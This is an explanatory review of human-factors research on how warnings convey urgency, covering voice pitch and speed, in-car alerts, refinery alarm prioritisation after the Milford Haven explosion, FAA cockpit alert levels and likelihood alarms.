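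Young and colleagues also looked at real crashes of Ford Escorts, which had a motorised shoulder belt and a lap belt that people had to fasten themselves. Between the 1991 and 1994 models, Ford changed the reminder on the sun visor until it closely followed the ANSI style. Lap-belt use was 58 per cent in the 1991 models, 60 per cent in the 1992 models, 65 per cent in the 1993 models and 58 per cent in the 1994 models. These figures rely largely on what occupants told investigators, but there is no obvious reason for people to have exaggerated more in one model year than another.

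None of the studies set out to test the standard, and several compared warnings that differed in content as well as format. A more controlled experiment did find an effect of colour. Sixty-five undergraduates used a two-part glue and a kit for testing pool water, each with a warning to wear gloves printed in red, green or black. More put on gloves when the warning was red than when it was green or black.

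The warning's location may explain the difference. These students were holding the product, while the people mixing chemicals never looked at the sign on the wall. Red could make someone more likely to notice or heed a warning already in view, but it cannot help much where nobody looks. For most products, putting the warning where people will see it at the right moment probably matters more than choosing between orange and yellow.

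### Separating the word from the voice

Spoken warnings avoid this problem because people can hear them without looking. Listeners respond both to what a word means and to how the speaker says it, much as readers respond to a label's word and colour. *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings* (Weedon, Hellier and colleagues, 2000) separated the two in experiments that Hellier and her colleagues published in full in 2002.

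Researchers recorded signal words in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles, and listeners' urgency ratings differed significantly between the styles. The researchers then measured the acoustic differences between the recordings and built them into synthetic speech. As predicted, listeners rated synthetic words as more urgent when the words had the acoustic features of the urgent recordings. A designer can therefore make a machine's voice sound urgent by adjusting a few acoustic features, without hiring an actor.

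A spoken word's meaning affects its perceived urgency separately from the tone of voice. Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) summarise several studies in which a word such as "danger" felt more urgent than "attention". Designers can therefore raise or lower urgency through both the word and the tone, but the two can conflict, as when "note" is spoken frantically or "danger" in a bored voice. Printed words can conflict with their colours in the same way, as in a red CAUTION or a green DEADLY.

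Abstract sounds may still be better than speech for showing priority. In *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings*, Edworthy, Walters and colleagues (2000) made three versions, at different levels of urgency, of the words "deadly", "warning" and "note" and of three abstract sounds with matching priorities. Listeners rated speech and abstract sounds equally urgent overall, but the ratings for the sounds covered a wider range. A system with several priority levels needs that range to distinguish them, which is a reason to keep an attention-getting sound before the spoken phrase, as Patterson did in aircraft.

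### The speed and pitch of a synthetic voice

The perceived urgency of speech can be measured in the same way as that of pulses and bursts. Hellier, Weedon and colleagues (2000), in *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, fitted Stevens's law to synthetic signal words spoken at different speeds. Park and Jang (1999), in *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, fitted it to a whole phrase, for pitch as well as speed.

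A speech synthesiser warned of a brake-oil leak in an imaginary car. Ten native English speakers and ten Koreans who had studied English for over ten years rated each version by writing a number and drawing a line. Four other volunteers had been excluded after failing a test of judging lines in proportion. Loudness stayed the same throughout. In an experiment that tested every combination of speed, pitch, voice and intonation, the average ratings changed as follows.

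| Change in the voice | Listeners | Rise in urgency |
|---|---|---|
| 140 to 200 words a minute | everyone | 70 per cent |
| Female-sounding to male-sounding | everyone | 22 per cent |
| Average pitch from 125 to 255 hertz | English | 18 per cent |
| Average pitch from 125 to 255 hertz | Korean | 38 per cent |
| Normal intonation to a flat monotone | English | 6 per cent |
| Normal intonation to a flat monotone | Korean | 14 per cent |

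Park and Jang then varied speed and pitch separately over six levels each. The exponent for speed was 1.687. The exponent for pitch was 0.879 among the English speakers and 1.057 among the Koreans. Hellier and colleagues found lower exponents for pulses, 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch.

To double the urgency, a voice would need to be 1.51 times as fast (2^(1/1.687)) or, for English speakers, 2.2 times as high in pitch (2^(1/0.879)). A voice speaking 160 words a minute would have to speed up to about 241, faster than any the listeners heard. The pitch would have to rise *to* 220 per cent of its starting value, a little over an octave, although Park and Jang write that it must be "increased 220%".

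The exponent for pitch looks too high compared with the results in the table. It predicts that a rise from 125 to 255 hertz should add about 87 per cent to the urgency for English speakers, but in the combined experiment it added only 18 per cent. The exponent for speed is more accurate, predicting a rise of 83 per cent when listeners reported 70 per cent.

One possible cause is that listeners spread their numbers over whatever range of sounds they heard, as they may have done in the 1989 experiments. The fastest voice spoke 1.8 times as fast as the slowest, and by the fitted law it felt about 2.8 times as urgent. The highest voice was 2.9 times as high as the lowest and felt about 2.6 times as urgent to English speakers. Speed's steeper slope may therefore be partly due to its narrower range. Speed also mattered more than pitch when both varied in the same session, so it probably does have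 the stronger effect for these voices, but the exact exponents are not safe to design from.

#### Male and female voices

Park and Jang's male-sounding voice got higher ratings, but some listeners said it was also harsher. In contrast, when Kate Walters and Edworthy at Plymouth asked undergraduates to rate words in different voices, both men and women found a fearful female voice the most urgent, Times Higher Education reported. Bazilinskyy and de Winter conclude from a wider set of studies that the speaker's sex has no clear effect. Designers would do better to test the available voices than to choose one by sex.

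### Evacuation announcements in Japan

Japanese towns broadcast emergency warnings through loudspeakers on poles. During the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, some people heard the calls to evacuate but stayed where they were. *Acoustic features correlated to perceived urgency in evacuation announcements* (Kobayashi, Hamada and Akagi, 2022) cites reports that calm, polite announcements may have kept people from recognising the danger. It also cites reports that there were fewer tsunami victims in municipalities where the announcements sounded urgent. Those municipalities may also have differed from others in terrain, sea walls or the time the wave took to arrive, so the comparison can't show how many lives an urgent voice saved.

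Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the features that make real announcements urgent. After an earthquake off Fukushima in November 2016 led to a tsunami forecast, they recorded 16 hours of television and chose 57 calls to evacuate by 14 announcers. Fifty people aged from their twenties to their sixties judged each one. The announcements that made more people think the situation was very dangerous also made more people say they would definitely obey, with a correlation of 0.74. This is evidence of what people intend to do, which can differ from what they do, as it did for the people who mixed chemicals without goggles.

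The researchers then took five recordings of one man telling viewers to get away now, in the same Japanese words but with different degrees of urgency. Using software that separates a voice into its components, they gave the least urgent recording the timing, pitch or spectrum (which here included the power of the voice) of the others. They also gave the most urgent recording these features from the less urgent ones.

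Ten listeners rated the urgency of the results by magnitude estimation. Giving one recording the pitch of another moved its urgency almost all the way to the other's. Timing and spectrum had much less effect. In a further test, 28 people described the recordings on scales of opposite adjectives. Faster speech seemed "busy" and "fast" to them, but not much more urgent in other respects. In a last experiment, the researchers separated the average pitch from its rises and falls. A higher average and larger fluctuations each raised urgency, but only weakly on their own.

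The test of pitch also changed timing, because the software had to match the lengths of two recordings before it could swap their pitch. Timing alone had little effect, so pitch is the likely cause, but the two might work together.

#### Why the results differ from Park and Jang's

Speed had the strongest influence on how urgent the synthetic English voice sounded, but little effect for the Japanese announcer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a trained announcer keeps to a clear, moderate speed even in an emergency, so their recordings varied little in speed, whereas a synthesiser has no such limit. The two studies' results may therefore differ because of the voices they used, not because their listeners responded to speed differently. If so, speed can make speech sound more urgent, but professional speakers mostly use pitch.

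Language may also contribute. Japanese distinguishes some words by pitch, which could make Japanese listeners more sensitive to it. Park and Jang's Korean listeners also responded more strongly to pitch than the native English speakers did. Park and Jang relate this to differences in how Korean and English use stress, but the explanation is tentative because each group had ten people and the groups also differed in how well they knew English.

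The studies also disagree about intonation. Korean listeners found a flat monotone the most urgent of five intonations, while the English speakers saw little difference between most of them. The Japanese listeners found larger rises and falls more urgent. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that their most urgent recording had both flat stretches and large swings, so the contrast between the two may matter. A company that sells one warning system in several countries should test its voice in each language, because an intonation that works in one may not work in another.

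One practical reason to convey urgency through pitch rather than speed on public loudspeakers is that fast speech is hard to follow outdoors, especially for older people. A warning that sounds urgent but can't be understood alarms people without informing them. In a separate experiment on spoken warnings, faster speech made the warnings feel more urgent but less clear. Among the 57 Japanese announcements, however, listeners rated the more urgent ones as clearer too.

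### Responses to urgent speech

An urgent voice does not always change how quickly people respond. In *The impact of spoken action words on performance*, Neely, Eriksson Sörman and Ljungberg (2018) asked 40 Swedish speakers to sort digits into odd and even while ignoring sounds in their headphones. The sound was usually a tone, but sometimes it was a man saying the Swedish for "stop" or "press", either calmly or as if warning a loved one of danger. His urgent voice was 70 to 85 per cent higher in pitch than his calm one.

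People took 483 milliseconds to respond after the tone and about 495 after "stop", however urgently the speaker said it. After "press" they took 489 to 491 milliseconds, which was not significantly slower than after the tone. The word's meaning had a small effect, and the urgency of the voice had no significant effect.

Ljungberg and others had earlier found that people responded faster after urgent speech, in a study that used eight words unrelated to the task. Neely and colleagues suggest that their own listeners may have become used to hearing the same two words, or that the words' link to a key press outweighed the tone of voice. Because these listeners were trying to ignore the voice, the experiment was more like overhearing someone else's alarm than receiving one's own.

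The Government of Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* describes a study in which Arrabito, who also led the study of Griffon alarms, asked people to identify spoken cockpit warnings. When other people were talking in the background, listeners were fastest and most accurate with a male voice speaking in either an urgent style or a monotone. Without the background speech, the speaker's sex made no difference. Arrabito warned against generalising about male and female voices from one study. The success of the monotone suggests that a voice that stands out from background speech can be as useful as one that sounds urgent.

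Spoken warnings to drivers give tone of voice less time to have an effect. Park and Jang followed earlier advice to use four to eight syllables, but NHTSA recommends a single word or a short phrase with as few syllables as possible. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) followed the NHTSA advice in a partly automated car, where a synthetic male voice said "left", "right" or "look" at the speech generator's normal speed. A driver who hears "left" learns which way to steer from the word itself. A higher or faster voice could add urgency only if the word remained easy to recognise.

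## Car alerts by sound, light and vibration

During one journey, a car may have to signal an imminent collision, lane drift, low tyre pressure and a new message. Drivers can ignore an irritating alert, and can often turn it off, so alerts have to be bearable as well as urgent.

Some of these events seem more urgent to drivers than others. In research for NHTSA reported in *Human Factors for Connected Vehicles*, Lerner, Robinson and colleagues (2014) showed 70 people clips of simulated driving and asked them to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it was to get information about each of 78 situations right away. Safety situations averaged 7.0, route-finding situations such as a coming turn 6.0, and conveniences 3.9. People also chose how the car should tell them, from interrupting everything to not telling them at all, and their choices largely followed their ratings.

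The researchers concluded that drivers roughly distinguish high threats that need immediate action, situations that need caution, and situations that aren't urgent. Drivers may misjudge the real hazard, but these impressions suggest that a car needs only about three grades of alert.

### Urgent sounds and annoying sounds

In three experiments reported in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems* (Marshall, Lee and Austria, 2007), 72 people imagined hearing an alert as a collision warning, a navigation prompt or a notice of new e-mail, and rated how urgent, annoying and appropriate it was. All nine sound properties that the researchers varied affected both urgency and annoyance, but four affected urgency substantially more than annoyance.

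| Affect urgency much more than annoyance | Affect both |
|---|---|
| length of each pulse | pattern of harmonics |
| gap between pulses | how abruptly the sound starts |
| share of the whole alert that sound fills | how abruptly it ends |
| type of sound | share of each burst that sound fills |
| | time between bursts |

Shortening the gaps between pulses was already the most efficient way to make a sound seem urgent, and these results suggest it is also one of the least irritating. A designer who wants more urgency should therefore try faster pulses first, then a more abrupt start.

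People's ratings of how appropriate an alert was closely followed how urgent it sounded when they imagined a collision, and how annoying it was when they imagined a less urgent event. Marshall and colleagues concluded that annoyance may deserve as much attention as urgency, particularly in systems for minor events.

The experiments probably understate the problem for messages. People only imagined the e-mail, and a chime that seems harmless in a listening test could become irritating after a month of daily use.

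*Relation between perceived urgency of alarm signals and psychoacoustic parameters* reports a French test of roughness and sharpness in which listeners disagreed about whether sharper sounds were more urgent. The results therefore offer carmakers little help in calculating urgency from standard measures of sound quality instead of running listening tests. If a company sharpened its collision warning to suit the majority, about three drivers in ten would probably find it less urgent than before.

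### Annoying alerts in a driving simulator

Wiese and Lee (2004), in *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, tested how such sounds affect drivers. Sixteen people in a simulator followed another car along a rural road. They also answered e-mail by voice to raise their bids in an online auction. A collision warning sounded when the car ahead braked, but half of the warnings were false.

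The urgent version of the warning was almost continuous and played at 78 decibels. The milder version paused after every three pulses and played at 61 decibels. Each driver heard only one version per drive and rated it at the end.

| | Urgent version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (0 to 10) | 4.93 | 4.98 |
| Annoyance (0 to 10) | 5.30 | 4.35 |
| Appropriateness (0 to 10) | 4.86 | 5.59 |
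| Workload (0 to 7) | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| Time from accelerator to brake | 780 milliseconds | 584 milliseconds |

Drivers found the harsher sound more annoying but not more urgent. Wiese and Lee suggest that drivers treated any collision warning as urgent because of what it meant, whatever it sounded like. The delay before rating may also have made the difference in urgency harder to detect, since comparing two sounds side by side is easier than judging one from memory.

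Drivers took their foot off the accelerator about 325 milliseconds sooner with the urgent version. They then took about 200 milliseconds longer to reach the brake, so they began braking only about 130 milliseconds sooner. At motorway speed, the car would still travel about four metres less before braking began. Wiese and Lee interpret the slower foot movement as a sign of control, because drivers who react early can brake more gently.

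Loudness could explain much of this gain. The milder version was only 7 decibels above the noise in the simulator, well below the 15 that Patterson recommended, so drivers may have found the louder one easier to detect.

A second experiment, with sixteen new drivers, varied how much of the warning was filled with sound (20 or 80 per cent) and how long the warning lasted. People in an earlier listening test had rated the urgency of these two densities at 38 and 61, but the ratings in the simulator did not differ significantly. Drivers again found the denser warning less appropriate (4.1 compared with 5.6). This time it did not make them release the accelerator significantly sooner, yet they took about a quarter of a second longer to move to the brake. That delay is therefore harder to explain as a benefit of reacting early.

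Drivers found the harsher sound less appropriate for a collision, whereas Marshall's listeners had wanted collision warnings to be urgent. False alarms are a likely reason for the difference. Marshall's listeners imagined a real collision, but half of the warnings in the simulator were false. Wiese and Lee advise designers to give urgency the most weight for critical warnings that are seldom false, and to give annoyance more weight for other warnings.

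Drivers who found the alerts more annoying also reported a higher workload, with a correlation of 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. Annoying sounds may make driving harder, but drivers who are already struggling may also be more easily annoyed. A larger difference in urgency between the collision warning and the e-mail alert, which urgency mapping recommends, was associated with a slightly lower workload only in the second experiment (−0.22).

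### One urgency scale for three senses

A carmaker can also use a light or a vibrating seat, but it then needs to know which vibration feels as urgent as a given sound. Carryl Baldwin, Bridget Lewis and others studied this at George Mason University in Virginia, and Baldwin co-wrote the 2014 report for NHTSA.

Their method uses Stevens's law to compare urgency across the senses. People rate signals in each sense for urgency from 0 to 100, and the researchers fit a separate curve to each property. Suppose urgency is kO^m for a sound with pulse rate O, and jV^n for a vibration with pulse rate V. A designer who wants an urgency of 60 sets the sound's rate to (60/k)^(1/m) and the vibration's rate to (60/j)^(1/n). The two signals should then feel equally urgent, although they may pulse at different speeds. Lerner and colleagues built a prototype tool that does this calculation in either direction.

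To get the curves, the researchers used 200-millisecond pulses in all three senses, separated by gaps of 9 to 475 milliseconds. The sounds came through headphones, and the visual signals were coloured words flashing on a picture of a dashboard. The vibrations came from a small device on the forearm just above the wrist, and white noise covered its buzz. The researchers also varied the pitch and loudness of the sounds, and the colour and wording of the visual signals. In a later stage, 29 people rated signals in all three senses while following a car in a simulator.

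The researchers then chose low, medium and high levels of urgency for each sense and tested them on 66 drivers in a more realistic simulator. Each driver faced four dangerous events, one without a warning and three with warnings in a single sense.

| Level | Gap between sounds | Gap between seat vibrations | Background of the word WARNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 302 milliseconds | 238 milliseconds | green |
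| Medium | 118 milliseconds | 118 milliseconds | yellow |
| High | 9 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | red |

Drivers' ratings after the test mostly matched the predictions. The colours were less distinct than expected, probably because a yellow message about speed was already on the screen.

Sound, light and vibration all produced signals from low to high urgency, and none clearly had the widest range. Sound got the highest urgency ratings. Light and vibration felt milder than sound at the low and medium levels but came closer to it at the top, so they can cover at least as much of the scale. Being milder at the low end also gives them an advantage for minor events. Sound was the most annoying and least acceptable of the three. The red display seemed highly urgent but was more acceptable than sounds or vibrations of similar urgency.

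A weakness of these comparisons is that each driver in the final test rated signals in only one sense, and people tend to spread their ratings over whatever range of signals they are given. A vibration rated 80 by someone who felt only vibrations may not seem as urgent as a sound rated 80 by someone who heard only sounds.

Warnings reduced crashes overall, with no significant difference between sound, light and vibration. In one of the most dangerous events, a car cut in and braked hard, and 10 of the 16 drivers without a warning hit it. Warnings did not significantly reduce the number of crashes in this event, but drivers who heard the most urgent sound slowed down more before impact than those warned by light or vibration, even though drivers liked sound least.

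### What vibrations mean on the road

The 2014 results suggested that vibration could signal a wide range of hazards. NHTSA published a less encouraging test in 2017, also with Lewis and Baldwin. People drove on a Maryland toll road at about 60 miles per hour while the car played 17 sounds and vibrated the seat in 9 patterns. After each signal, they said whether it was an alarm, a notice about the car's status or a social notification, such as a text message.

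Drivers noticed the vibrations reliably, even with music playing, but they most often interpreted each of the nine patterns as a social notification. One vibration can evidently feel more urgent than another without making a driver think of a crash. Mobile phones may be the reason, since many people associate vibration mainly with new messages.

Sounds conveyed danger more clearly. Earlier research had produced criteria for an urgent crash warning, and the researchers now added a limit on pulse length:

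- a fundamental frequency of at least 1,000 hertz but below 2,500
- at least three harmonics
- full strength for at least 70 per cent of the time
- gaps of more than 15 milliseconds and no more than 125
- pulses no longer than 200 milliseconds

On the road, 84 to 98 per cent of drivers recognised sounds as alarms when they met the four older criteria. In a simulator, a sound that met all five criteria did not significantly reduce the number of collisions the first time drivers faced a sudden hazard. But those who collided were going 31 miles per hour on average, compared with 45 for drivers without a warning.

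People sorted sounds fastest when the sounds met nearly all of the criteria or none. They were slower with sounds in between, which could be either alarms or notifications. Drivers may therefore take longer to identify alerts if a carmaker uses many finely graded sounds in the middle of the scale, which is another reason to stay close to three levels.

### Flashing and bright lights

Flash rate, the visual equivalent of pulse rate, seems to have less influence on perceived urgency. *Equating Perceived Urgency Across Auditory, Visual, and Tactile Signals* (2012) reports that shorter gaps between pulses raised urgency more than annoyance for sounds and vibrations, but had relatively little effect for visual signals. However, *Perceptions of implied hazard for visual and auditory alerting signals* reports that people associated faster flashing with greater hazard, and red lights with more hazard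 than yellow or blue ones.

The kind of signal may explain the disagreement. A plain warning light conveys urgency mainly through its colour and flashing, but the visual signals on the George Mason dashboard also contained words such as "danger" and "notice". When carmakers display a word, the choice of word and colour probably matters more than how fast it flashes.

A more conspicuous light can delay the response. In *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* (Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues, 2024), 20 people did an abstract visual task and sometimes had to respond to an alert at the edge of the screen. They looked at the alert sooner when the frame around it had a higher contrast, but then took longer to respond, because the bright frame made it harder to see the small detail they had to report. Louder tones sped up both the glance and the response.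 The task involved no driving, but a car display has the same problem if the driver has to read something inside a glaring border. In a further experiment, Einhäuser and colleagues found a best duration for the frame, which suggests that a display should attract the eye and then become less conspicuous.

### Raising urgency with less annoyance

Instead of making a single signal harsher, a car can alert the driver through a second sense as well. *Effectiveness of Bimodal Versus Unimodal Alerts for Distracted Drivers* (Lewis, Penaranda and colleagues, 2013) reports that distracted drivers responded faster to highly urgent signals than to mild ones, and faster to signals in two senses than in one. They also missed fewer of the two-sense signals. The advantage of using two senses was particularly clear over mild signals in one sense when drivers had a lot to remember. A carmaker could therefore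 grade its alerts by the number of senses they use. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that used sound and a display for urgent cases but only sound for less urgent ones, to reduce the load on the driver.

A warning can seem more urgent without being more annoying. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Hypoglycemia Warning for Drivers With Type 1 Diabetes* compared three ways to warn drivers with diabetes about low blood sugar. In a simulator, the standard warning averaged 1.9 for urgency and 2.3 for annoyance, while a voice with a light averaged 3.1 and 0.5. On real roads, the voice and light again seemed more urgent and less annoying, although the difference in annoyance was smaller. Individual ratings varied widely. A spoken warning may irritate people less because they know at once what the warning is about.

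Drivers may also accept some annoyance if a warning suits the situation. *TriDrive* (2026) compared a new driver-monitoring system, which takes account of the driver, the vehicle and the road, with the one in openpilot, a driver-assistance program. Ten of 14 drivers rated the new system's warnings as more appropriate. But of the 12 who rated both systems for annoyance, six found the new one more annoying and none found it less so. Some complained that its warnings were loud or frequent, or that they did not know why the warnings were given. The researchers suggest varying the loudness and waiting for a sustained sign of risk before warning, but they tested neither change.

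Designers should also avoid adding urgency in every way at once. Einhäuser and colleagues describe a simulator study in which "danger" worked better at 70 decibels than at 85, while "notice" worked better at 85. A loud "danger" performed about as poorly as a quiet "notice", so a very urgent word may not need a loud voice.

Together, these studies support using strong, fast sounds to warn of collisions, as long as false alarms are rare. Drivers will tolerate such a sound when it helps them avoid a crash but resent it for a message that could have waited. A new e-mail needs at most a soft sound or a mild visual signal.

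Sometimes an e-mail alert should be delayed. In Wiese and Lee's first experiment, an e-mail alert that came 300 milliseconds before a collision warning slowed the driver's response to a braking car by 240 milliseconds. In their second, an alert one second before the warning made drivers respond 270 milliseconds sooner, perhaps because they eased off the accelerator to prepare for the e-mail. Wiese and Lee propose that the collision system hold back e-mail alerts whenever a risk of collision seems to be developing. It could do this on weak evidence, because a late e-mail notice does the driver almost no harm. They do not expect drivers to accept the same treatment for phone calls, since a false alarm would cut off a conversation for no apparent reason.

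## How refineries and cockpits assign a hazard level

Before a designer can match a signal to a hazard, someone has to rank the hazards. A carmaker can rank a few dozen events by asking drivers, but an oil refinery has thousands of alarms, and engineers have to give each one a priority. If they give nearly every alarm top priority, operators cannot tell which to handle first, even when the signals are well designed.

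### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people, none of them seriously. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to steady it. Meanwhile, the outlet valve of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Flammable liquid filled the vessel and overflowed into the pipes that lead to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. A pipe there failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

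Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its report on the accident in 1997. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. They did not realise that the vessel was filling behind a closed valve. They also failed to act in time on an alarm for a high liquid level in the flare drum, which is meant to catch liquid before it reaches the flare. Of the control system's 2,040 alarms, 87 per cent were high priority, including many that only gave information.

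The priorities could hardly help the operators because so many alarms were high priority. If the final 275 alarms had the same mix of priorities as the whole system, about 239 were high priority, so ignoring the rest would have spared an operator only 36. If only 5 per cent had been high priority, there would have been about 14, or one every 47 seconds. The real number would probably have been larger, because serious alarms are more likely to go off in an accident. Better priorities would have made the flare drum's alarm easier to find, but the operators also needed far fewer alarms.

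Alarm priorities tend to creep upwards because an engineer who assigns a low priority may get the blame if an operator overlooks the alarm, whereas nobody can trace an accident to a single decision to assign a high one. Each high priority can seem cautious, but it makes every other high-priority alarm slightly harder to notice, and the combined effect is dangerous.

### Ranking by severity and time

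The accident led the HSE to look at alarms more critically and to produce guidance, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Two documents now set out the usual method for process plants: EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation first published in 2009. The contents list for the third edition of EEMUA 191 includes rules for priorities, a definition of an alarm and performance targets for the whole system (EEMUA, 2015).

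In a method called rationalisation, a team that includes operators and engineers goes through the alarms one at a time and asks what the operator should do in response to each. If there is nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a message. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response. The team then sets the alarm's priority based on how severe the consequences would be if nobody responded and how long the operator would have to prevent them.

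Each company chooses its own categories and time limits. A simple version might look like this:

| Time left to respond | Minor harm | Major harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 minutes | medium | high | high |
| 3 to 10 minutes | low | medium | high |
| 10 to 30 minutes | low | low | medium |

Suppose three faults occur at once. A vessel of flammable liquid will overflow in 8 minutes and could cause an explosion. A compressor is losing oil pressure, which will wreck its bearings in 5 minutes but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A filter is clogging and will spoil a batch of product in 20 minutes. The team rates the harm as severe for the vessel, major for the compressor and minor for the filter, so their alarms get high, medium and low priority. If all three alarms were high priority, the operator would have to work out this order during the emergency.

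The priority also depends on the level at which engineers set the alarm. If the vessel's alarm sounded at a lower liquid level, 25 minutes before an overflow, the same hazard would get only medium priority. This is reasonable, because the operator would have time to deal with the compressor first. The HSE wants alarms set early enough for operators to finish their response before the situation escalates. But an earlier alarm will also sound more often for levels that would have settled by themselves.

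#### Keeping the top level rare

Both documents recommend giving about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. ISA-18.2 also allows a fourth, highest level for less than 1 per cent. At Milford Haven, a 5 per cent share would have meant about 100 high-priority alarms instead of nearly 1,800.

These figures are more useful as a check than as a quota. If a team finds that 30 per cent of its alarms are high priority, it has probably defined severe harm too broadly or set many alarms to sound too late. It should correct those faults rather than hide them by downgrading real emergencies to reach 5 per cent. A plant with the right proportions can still overwhelm its operators if a few high-priority alarms go off constantly. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) therefore links rationalisation to a measure of how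 many critical alarms each operator receives per hour.

EEMUA 191 also has targets for the total number of alarms. Up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset count as manageable. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at more than 25 times that rate.

#### Letting operators hear the priority

Operators benefit from a ranking only if they can perceive it. *The Design of an Auditory Alarm Concept for a Paper Mill*, by Sirkka, Fagerlönn and colleagues, describes a Swedish control room where the alarms sounded too similar and operators concentrated on silencing them. One shift turned off the loudspeakers and forgot to tell the next shift.

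The researchers worked with the operators to design new sounds. For the wood-chipping section, an alarm of very low urgency was just the sound of a breaking twig. One musical note before that sound meant low urgency, two meant medium and three meant high. A high-urgency alarm played ten times, 12 seconds apart, and started again after two minutes if nobody acknowledged it. A low-urgency alarm played only twice. The alarms became quieter as they repeated, whereas Patterson's warnings returned at full urgency if a fault persisted.

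After 11 weeks with the final version, operators found it significantly easier to tell how urgent the wood-chipping alarms were. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average rating rose from −0.82 to 1.04 for usefulness and from −1.05 to 1.21 for how pleasant and likeable the sounds were. These are large improvements, but the operators had helped design the sounds and may have been inclined to like them. The researchers also changed the direction of the sounds and how often they repeated, and they did not measure how operators responded to faults.

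### Warning, caution and advisory in the cockpit

Airliner designers rank alerts mainly by time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has applied its present rule since January 2011. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) defines three levels, much like those Patterson took from the airline industry in 1982:

| Level | The crew must know | The crew must act | Colour |
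|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | immediately | immediately | red |
| Caution | immediately | later | amber or yellow |
| Advisory | but not immediately | possibly, later | any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses. Advisories usually need only one, and designers can put them on a display that the crew check from time to time. Advisories cannot be green because green usually means everything is normal.

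The word "caution" therefore means something different in a cockpit than on a product label. ANSI uses it for hazards that could cause minor or moderate injury, whereas in a cockpit it can refer to a serious problem that the crew can deal with in a few minutes.

Ranking by time alone would also change the order of the three refinery faults. The compressor would come before the vessel, because its bearings will fail in 5 minutes and the vessel will not overflow for 8. The aircraft rule has no separate scale for severity, so severity matters only indirectly. The rule works partly because few conditions in an airliner need an immediate response unless they threaten the flight, whereas many fast faults in a refinery only cost money.

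The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) divides the top level further. Some hazards, such as windshear or flying towards the ground, leave so little time that a general alarm and a red light would be too slow. Each needs its own voice message or tone and a visual alert directly in front of each pilot. These time-critical warnings take priority over all others. Only one alert should normally sound at a time, and a more urgent alert must interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response.

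The same fault can also need different priorities at different times. The guidance allows designers to raise the level of some alerts in certain phases of flight, and to hold others back when the distraction could itself cause a hazard. A refinery with one fixed priority for each alarm cannot do this. For example, a low flow that matters in normal running may be expected during startup, when its alarm will add to the alarm flood.

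#### Protecting the meaning of red

The FAA prevents inflation of alert levels by defining them strictly and limiting the use of their colours, rather than by setting a target like the 5 per cent one. Designers may use red, amber and yellow for other purposes only if this does not weaken the alerts. For example, the FAA accepts these colours on weather radar and terrain maps, where they mark areas to avoid. It warns that crews who see them too often could become desensitised, which would slow their responses and cause errors.

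False alerts can have the same effect, so the rule requires designers to prevent inappropriate alerts. Crews must also be able to suppress the sound or flashing of a faulty alert that interferes with flying. The control for this must not be one they could press by reflex, which guards against the automatic cancelling that worried Patterson.

### Showing how likely the hazard is

The refinery method and the FAA's levels largely leave out probability. An alarm for a severe hazard gets the same priority whether it is nearly certain or probably false. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed a signal that shows how likely the alarm is to be correct.

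An ordinary alarm has one threshold and sounds whenever the evidence of a fault exceeds it. A likelihood alarm adds one or more higher thresholds, so weak evidence produces a mild signal, such as a yellow light, and strong evidence produces a more urgent one, such as a red light. This gives the operator more information about the strength of the evidence, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

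Sorkin and his colleagues tested graded alarms, which showed likelihood through colour or synthetic speech, while people also did a tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that when tracking was difficult, people using the graded alarms did better at the task the alarms were meant to help with. The graded alarms made no difference to tracking.

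#### Thirty students and a hundred alarms

The benefit can be large when most alarms are false. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) asked 30 students to do two flying-related tasks while alarms reported possible engine faults. Students had to turn to another screen to check an alarm. Each student used an ordinary alarm for one half-hour session and a likelihood alarm for another.

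| Alarm | Signal | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yellow, WARNING, 500 hertz | 100 | 18 | 18 per cent |
| Likelihood, low | yellow, WARNING, 500 hertz | 84 | 4 | 5 per cent |
| Likelihood, high | red, DANGER, 2,500 hertz | 16 | 14 | 88 per cent |

With the likelihood alarm, students checked 80 per cent of the true alarms, up from 56 per cent, and 27 per cent of the false ones, down from 54 per cent. On average, they left about four of the 18 real faults unchecked, down from eight. The share of true alarms they checked rose more when their other tasks were harder.

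The students' scores also depended on their decisions, with the largest penalties for ignoring a real fault. For a student who then diagnosed the engines correctly, checking an alarm was worthwhile if it had more than one chance in seven of being true. Ordinary alarms were therefore just reliable enough to be worth checking every time, but students ignored nearly half of them. Mild likelihood alarms were not worth checking, although four of them signalled real faults. Ignoring real faults is acceptable in a game with points, but an operator could not safely ignore them if one might cause an explosion.

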